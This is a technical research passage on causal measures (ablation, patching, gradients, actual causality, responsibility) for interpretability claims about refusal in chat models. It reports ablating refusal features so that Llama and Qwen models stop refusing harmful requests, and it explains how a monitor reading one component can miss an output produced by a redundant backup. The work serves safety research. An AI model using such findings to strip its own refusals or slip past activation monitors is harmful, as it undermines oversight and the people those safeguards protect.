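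The self-reference features are more important than the harm features when judged by refusal rate, but less important when judged by content, where their 95% interval, from $-0.15$ to $+0.55$, includes zero. The ablation mostly changed the form of the answers. The judge classed 65% of them as formal refusals and 35% as deflections before the ablation, and 40% and 50% afterwards.

The model was therefore still declining or deflecting 90% of these questions when the phrase classifier counted 35% as refusals. Khindkar and Povarova say their classifier also counts deflections, but it must have missed many of the new ones. For the self-reference features, the results support only the claim that they cause the formal wording of these refusals. The claim that the harm features cause some refusals of harmful requests holds under both scores, although the test used at most 20 requests per category.

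The table shows a similar contrast between Llama and Qwen. The average refusal rate fell by more than half in both families, but the content score rose about five times as much in Qwen. The paper describes the altered models' answers as coherent and useful, but Llama's low content score suggests that many of its answers no longer counted as refusals yet gave little harmful help. The claim that these neurons cause the refusal therefore has more support in Qwen. For Llama, it is safer to say that they cause the usual form of refusal.

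In a separate experiment, Khindkar and Povarova added the direction for harmful content while the model answered questions about itself. Words such as "harmful" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 for random directions. The refusal rate changed little, staying above 80%. A direction derived from harmful requests can thus change the style of a refusal the model would have made anyway.

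Gradient-based measures have a related problem because they need a single number to differentiate. For refusal, researchers often use the probability of a first word such as "I" compared with one such as "Here". Yeo and colleagues found that attribution patching with this measure often selected irrelevant features, and changing those features had little effect on complete answers. It worked much better when they first restricted the search to features close to the refusal direction. A high score on the first word is evidence that a feature causes the answer to begin like a refusal, but researchers still need the full answer to tell whether the model refuses.

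## Which measure each kind of safety claim needs

In almost all of the eight cases, the measures disagree because the effect of changing one component depends on what the rest of the network does. The cases differ in which measure misleads, and in which direction:

| Case | Misleading measure | Error | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and cancelling gradients, Pythia-12B | Gradient | Usually too low | Patching the component exactly |
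| Duplicate sources in attention, Llama-3.2 1B | Gradient and single ablation | Too low | Removing both attention scores |
| Backup heads, GPT-2 Small | Single ablation | Too low | Removing the name movers first |
| Whole layers, Chinchilla 7B | Ablation | Too low | Measuring later layers' direct effects again after the ablation |
| Single heads, Pythia and Llama | Direct effect | Usually too high | Ablating the head and tracking normalisation and later neurons |
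| True-or-false verdicts, four models | Zero, mean and resample ablation | Either way | Changing the activation in measured steps |
| Learned directions, GPT-2 Small | Subspace patching | Too high | Patching the whole layer |
| Refusal, several chat models | Ablation scored by refusal phrases | Too high | Judging the complete answer |

Whether a measurement is wrong depends on the claim it is used to support. Ablating a layer in Chinchilla 7B had a small effect because later layers made up for most of the loss. That result correctly measures what happens when the layer is removed, but underestimates what the layer was contributing. The rows for Chinchilla and for single heads describe this gap between removal effect and contribution from opposite sides.

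### Two networks with the same outputs

Two very small networks show how much the choice of measure matters. In the first, two components feed an output that saturates:

$$y=\min(1,\,a+b).$$

In the second, $a$ writes the answer and a backup writes $c=(1-a)\,b$, which is zero as long as $a$ is 1:

$$y=a+(1-a)\,b .$$

This is the network that Gong and colleagues used in their proof about dormant backups. In both networks, $a=b=1$ on the clean input and $a=b=0$ on the corrupted one. The sizes of the effects are:

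| Measure | $a$ or $b$ in $\min(1,a+b)$ | $a$ in the backup network | $b$ in the backup network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times change, clean input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablating it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoising it alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating it after the other is gone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ablating both together | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Ablating it with the backup's output held at 0 | no backup | 1 | 0 |

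Integrated gradients averages the slope as both components rise together from 0 to 1. In the first network, the slope is 1 until each component reaches one half, then 0. In the second, the slope for $a$ is $1-b$, which falls evenly from 1 to 0. The average is one half in both networks.

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. It adds the components one at a time in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the output:

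$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(y(S\cup\{i\})-y(S)\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of components and $y(S)$ is the output when only the set $S$ is present. In these networks, whichever component is added first raises the output by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets one half. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small form about $2\times10^{43}$ sets, so researchers would have to sample them.

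Only the last row distinguishes $a$ from $b$ in the backup network. Both networks output 1 unless $a$ and $b are both absent, so a measure that only switches $a$ and $b$ on and off and reads $y$ can't tell the networks apart. It also can't tell a component that produces the output from a backup that is inactive until the other component is removed. That distinction requires intervening on $c$.

Shapley values and integrated gradients give scores that add up to the total effect, which is useful for dividing credit, but the scores don't show what would happen without a given component. In $y=ab$, ablating either component removes the whole output, yet both methods assign one half to each. A component whose removal changes nothing can also score one half.

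### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers of causation have argued about these two structures for decades. A common starting point, also used in law, is the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. The test fails when Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and either rock alone would have broken it, because neither throw passes the test. If both rocks hit together, this is *overdetermination*, like the first network. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, it is *preemption*, like the backup network.

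*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) brought this literature to interpretability and classed backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption. Mueller expects a simple ablation to find the first component and miss only its backup. That is true if the backup makes up for only part of the lost effect. In the toy network, the backup makes up for all of it, so ablating one component at a time misses both.

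In 2024 Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The duplicate attention scores in Llama-3.2 1B now look like a good candidate, because removing two of them together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

Mueller argues that the few redundant components a fast search misses would be a biased sample, because a network may store some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others. Mueller proposes ablating components where they are active, injecting high activations where they aren't, and counting a component if either intervention changes the behaviour. This finds every component in both toy networks, but it doesn't distinguish $a$ from its backup.

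### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, proposed that an effect need not depend on its cause in the actual situation, as long as it does so under certain contingencies. The difficulty is deciding which contingencies to allow. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, settled on a strict rule, under which one may freeze other variables at the values they actually had but may not give them new ones. A set of variables $X$ is then an *actual cause* of an outcome if

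- $X$ had its given values and the outcome occurred;
- there is some set $W$ of other variables such that, with $W$ frozen at its actual values, changing $X$ prevents the outcome;
- no smaller part of $X$ meets these conditions.

In the backup network, removing $a$ while freezing $c$ at its actual value of 0 reduces the output to 0, so $a$ is an actual cause. Removing $b$ has no effect, regardless of what is frozen, because $a$ still supplies the answer, so $b$ is not an actual cause. In the first network, removing $a$ while freezing $b$ at 1 leaves the output at 1. Only removing both changes the output, so the pair is the cause and each component is what Halpern calls part of a cause.

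The test for an actual cause in the backup network is therefore the direct effect of changing $a$ while holding every other component at its original value. McGrath and colleagues asked whether responsibility belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network or to the circuits that compensate for its loss, and suggested using actual causality to decide. Under Halpern's definition, it belongs to the layer that acts in the intact network.

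The direct effect isn't the right test in every network, though, because the definition leaves the choice of $W$ open. The test is the direct effect if $W$ contains every other component, and the total effect, which is the but-for test, if $W$ is empty. Many components need a $W$ that contains only some of the others. An S-inhibition head in GPT-2 Small works by influencing the name movers, so freezing them would hide what it does. Freezing only the suspected backups would preserve the head's effect through the name movers.

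A full search takes a lot of computation because there are many possible sets. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) adopts the modified definition for neural networks partly because that definition has lower computational complexity than the earlier versions.

The definition also has a known weakness. In an example Halpern discusses, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote is removed, the victim dies, so under the definition the antidote caused the survival. That seems wrong, because without the antidote there would have been no poison.

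Erasure has the same structure. Suppose a model refuses whenever three outputs add up to at least 1. Component $a$ writes 1, an eraser writes the negative of $a$'s output, and an unrelated component writes 1, so the total is 1 and the model refuses. If the eraser is frozen at $-1$, removing $a$ lowers the total to 0 and the model complies, so $a$ counts as a cause. But if the eraser can respond, it writes 0 when $a$ is removed. The unrelated component alone then keeps the total at 1, and the model still refuses.

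The verdict can also depend on how one divides the network into parts. Halpern and Pearl accept that two closely related models of the same situation can disagree about causes, and regard this as a feature. The first toy network could compute its output with two neurons:

$$\min(1,a+b)=\operatorname{ReLU}(a+b)-\operatorname{ReLU}(a+b-1).$$

On the clean input, the two neurons output 2 and 1. If we freeze the second neuron at 1 and remove $a$, the output is $1-1=0$. Now $a$ is an actual cause by itself, and by symmetry so is $b$, although the function hasn't changed. A claim that some head "caused" a refusal should therefore state which components the researcher treated as separate and which of those they froze.

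### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number. If the outcome depends on a cause only after at least $k$ other variables have changed from their actual values, the cause has a *degree of responsibility* of

$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

Each component of the first network gets one half, because the other has to go before it matters. In the backup network, $a$ gets 1 and $b$ gets 0. (Their paper uses an earlier version of the definition, which also lets other variables take new values.)

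Responsibility scores look like Shapley values, but they don't have to add up to 1. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters have to switch before a sixth can change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. Each voter's Shapley value is 1/11, because the 11 equal values have to add up to 1. In $y=ab$, both components have a responsibility of 1, so responsibility distinguishes a needed component from a redundant one.

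Chockler and Halpern also raised, in effect, the off-distribution objection. If we remove Suzy's throw and freeze Billy's rock as a miss, his perfect throw misses an intact bottle. If we rule that out as unreasonable, Suzy's responsibility drops from 1 to one half. The network equivalent is $a=0$, $b=1$, $c=0$, a state the backup network never produces by itself. This is less of a concern for a direct effect on the logits, because the final stream is a sum and only the normalisation and unembedding come after it. If the freeze is in the middle of a network, later components may respond abnormally to the unusual state.

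### Causes of causes

Mueller also points out that dependence at each link of a causal chain doesn't guarantee dependence from end to end. For example, a hiker ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them and survives because they duck, but they don't survive because of the boulder. End-to-end dependence does follow in some cases, such as when everything has to pass through the middle link and the first link can set it to any value.

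Detection heads drive part of the activity of refusal heads, and refusal heads may drive refusals, but these two findings together are not evidence that detection heads cause refusals. Testing that requires changing the detection heads and checking how the model's answer changes.

Mueller advises keeping some links that have no measurable effect on the output, because they can explain how a network builds up an intermediate concept. In Pythia-70M, a circuit for continuing numbered lists contained a "next item" feature with nothing leading into it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the output, and found a chain from features for single numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

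### Necessity and sufficiency

Interpretability papers usually put these questions more simply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, calls a component *necessary* if removing it eliminates the behaviour, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. It gives ablation as the test of necessity, and patching a clean activation into a corrupted run as the test of sufficiency.

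The patching test for sufficiency is weaker than the definition, because every other component is still active in the corrupted run and may contribute most of what produces the behavior. A successful patch shows that the component is enough when combined with whatever the corrupted prompt leaves in place.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that an average effect from patching a component does not show that the model needs that component. If patching changes the model's behaviour on average, the component is one way to control that behaviour, but there may be others. The paper treats necessity as a claim about a specific input, which requires the researcher to specify what stays fixed.

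Researchers can also express necessity and sufficiency as probabilities. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that switching a feature off would have changed the outcome, among cases where the feature and the outcome were both present. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that switching the feature on would have produced the outcome, among cases where both were absent. In the first toy network, $a$ scores 0 on necessity and 1 on sufficiency. The probability that the output would be present with $a$ on and absent with $a$ off depends on the mix of prompts, and is one half if clean and corrupted inputs are equally common.

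In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a bound on this combined probability to choose which attention heads to adjust so that a model writes less toxic text. They estimate it from recorded activations with a statistical model, because they consider the exact counterfactuals infeasible to observe. They describe their score as a way to select components, not as a full causal identification. If $a$ and $b$ are always active together, recordings alone can't show which one the output depends on, but anyone with the weights can test a counterfactual by changing a head and running the prompt again.

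Heimersheim and Nanda used AND and OR gates to explain why noising and denoising find different components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added the ADDER gate, in which each input contributes its own share. Noising finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates, and denoising finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates. A connection that only noising finds should therefore belong to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds should belong to an OR gate, and one that both find should belong to an ADDER gate.

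Chen and colleagues sorted the connections of GPT-2 Small this way on the John-and-Mary task, then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, and clearly more for ADDER gates. Removing one did little for OR gates, but that result was almost guaranteed, because they had put connections in that group for having little effect under noising.

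The inputs of OR gates almost always came from heads with the same role in the known circuit, while those of AND gates usually came from heads with different roles. Circuits found with both noising and denoising varied less between random seeds than circuits found with noising alone, and removing them damaged the model more.

The estimated share of each gate type is less reliable. One search method found nearly equal numbers of all three types, while another found mostly ADDER connections. The sorting also misclassifies ADDER connections unless the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. The OR category includes both overdetermination and preemption, because the two have the same outputs.

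### Interactions between components

The interaction, or noising effect minus denoising effect, is $0-1=-1$ for either component of the first toy network. Vaidyanathan and colleagues proved that for a smooth network it equals

$$\delta_M^{\top}\,\bar H\,\delta_B ,$$

where $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and $\bar H$ is the average curvature of the rest of the network. If the two prompts are nearly identical, both changes are small and the two kinds of patching agree.

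In GPT-2 Small, how closely the noising and denoising rankings of attention heads matched depended on how the paired prompts differed. The rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when two subject–verb agreement prompts differed by one word. On the John-and-Mary sentences, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

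Choosing close prompts just to make the measures agree would be a mistake. When the names were swapped, none of the four induction heads ranked in the top 26 by noising, probably because both sentences contain a repeated name for them to detect. With unrelated names, one of those heads ranked second.

Each kind of patching also understates the importance of some heads on this task. Head 9.9, a name mover, had the largest denoising effect of any head, 2.58, but an interaction of $-2.28$ reduced its noising effect to 0.29, which ranked twelfth. The heads that detect repeated names had denoising effects near zero because their contribution depends on other heads also being active.

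Interactions can reverse the sign of a component's effect. Ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by about 4.8, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads raise the margin by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated.

Methods that look reliable on artificial networks may not have been tested on this problem. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. In 99 of 129 such transformers, the interaction was essentially zero everywhere.

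### Disagreement without repair

Patching and ablation can also disagree in a network with no interactions at all. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies a model whose decision is the sign of a sum of component outputs. Let component $i$ contribute $\alpha_i(x)$ on input $x$. Patching its value from input A into input B changes the sum by

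$$\alpha_i(A)-\alpha_i(B),$$

while deleting the component changes it by $-\alpha_i(B)$. Neither number limits the other.

In the simplest example, two components each contribute $-½$ on B and 1 on A, so the sums are $-1$ on B and 2 on A. Patching either component's value from A into B raises the sum from $-1$ to ½, which flips the decision. Deleting either component raises the sum only to $-½$, which leaves the decision unchanged.

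Khemais attributes this to redundancy and points out that the pattern looks like self-repair, although no repair has occurred. The more basic reason is that the patch moves the component by 1.5, three times as far as the deletion, which moves it by 0.5. On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, the deletion stops at $+⅓$ and the patch goes to $-1$. The theorem is about editing weights, but Khemais also proves that, for a single component, editing the weights and making the matching change to the activation give identical results throughout the network. Comparing patching and ablation at the same dose is therefore a useful step before looking for backups.

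### Direct or total effect as "the" importance

Papers often report a single number as a component's importance, and the direct effect is a good candidate. It measures what the component contributed in the actual run. With the normalisation held fixed, the direct effects add up to the margin, so each can be described as a share of it. The direct effect also doesn't depend on spare capacity elsewhere. If a perfect backup is added to the network, the original component's total effect drops to zero, even though the component does exactly what it did before. Its direct effect stays the same, which seems right if importance means what a component does.

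The argument for the total effect is that it measures what an engineer will see after disabling a component in a deployed model, where the later layers will respond to the change. McGrath and colleagues considered it reasonable to define importance by the damage that removal does, though their results then complicated the idea. The total effect covers every route to the output, including those through later attention heads, so it applies to components anywhere in the text. It also excludes signals that are cancelled before they reach the output, whereas the direct effect of $a$ stays the same even if an added component cancels everything $a$ writes.

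Each of these additions distorts one measure but not the other, so no single number works for both kinds of claim. The direct effect is the better default for claims about what happened in a particular run, and the total effect is better for claims about what would happen after a change. Reporting both takes little more work than reporting the total effect alone, and the difference between them is an estimate of the compensation.

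### Five claims about a refusal

| Claim | Measure | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| This part produced this refusal | Direct effect on this prompt, or ablation with the backups frozen | Credits a signal that later components erase |
| Without it, the model would have complied | Total effect on this prompt, judged on the complete answer | The replacement value inserts false information |
| Activating it is enough | Denoising, at a strength that real prompts produce | The patch works through a path the model doesn't normally use |
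| Nothing else would take over | Joint and conditional ablation | The search misses the components that take over |
| Reading it predicts refusal | Accuracy on new prompts | The correlation breaks on other kinds of prompt |

The claim that a part produced a particular refusal is about one prompt, so an average over many prompts can't establish it. An attention head that usually writes much of the refusal signal may have written none of it this time. If the part acts only through later components, its direct effect on the answer is zero, and the better test is to ablate it while holding suspected backups at their original outputs. The researcher should also check whether later components cancelled the part's signal. If either of two parts was enough on its own to produce the refusal, the researcher should say that they produced it together.

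Ablation is the right measure for the claim that the model would have complied without a given component. If another component compensates and the model still refuses, the claim is false, so self-repair doesn't cause an error here. The main risk is the choice of replacement value. In Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, Zhou and colleagues got very different results from spreading heads' attention equally and from scaling down their output. The claim should therefore name the replacement, preferably the component's value on a matched harmless request. Chat models also choose their words partly at random, so a single changed answer may be due to chance unless the researcher fixes the random draws or compares many samples.

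A claim that activating a component is enough to cause refusal needs evidence that the model refuses a harmless request after the component is patched. Almost all of Joad and colleagues' refusal directions pass this test, even though removing a single direction often stopped few refusals. If the patch sets the activation far above any level that harmful requests produce, a refusal shows only that the model can be pushed into refusing.

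No practical number of tests can prove the claim that **nothing else would take over**, though one counterexample refutes it. Llama-2-7b-chat, for example, has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Conditional co-ablation narrows the search if the researcher already knows some of the components.

Labels from earlier work can't replace testing whether a component takes over when others are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked the documented backup heads in GPT-2 Small and found that three of the four that behave most like name movers had about the same noising effect whether or not the name movers were present. Head 10.2 did respond, going from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 went from hurting the task by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. A researcher can fairly report only that no component in a stated set took over on the prompts tested. This limit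 matters most when removing a dangerous behaviour, because a single overlooked backup could preserve it.

**Reading it predicts refusal.** A monitor can read a component that doesn't cause the output. If $a$ and $b$ are always active together in the backup network, $b$ predicts the output perfectly without contributing to it. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

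Prediction can fail on an unfamiliar kind of prompt, as it often did when Son and colleagues tested probes for knowledge refusals on safety refusals. Redundancy adds another risk, because a monitor that reads only $a$ misses the answer when $a$ is inactive and the backup produces it. A monitor placed after the two signals merge would detect either one.
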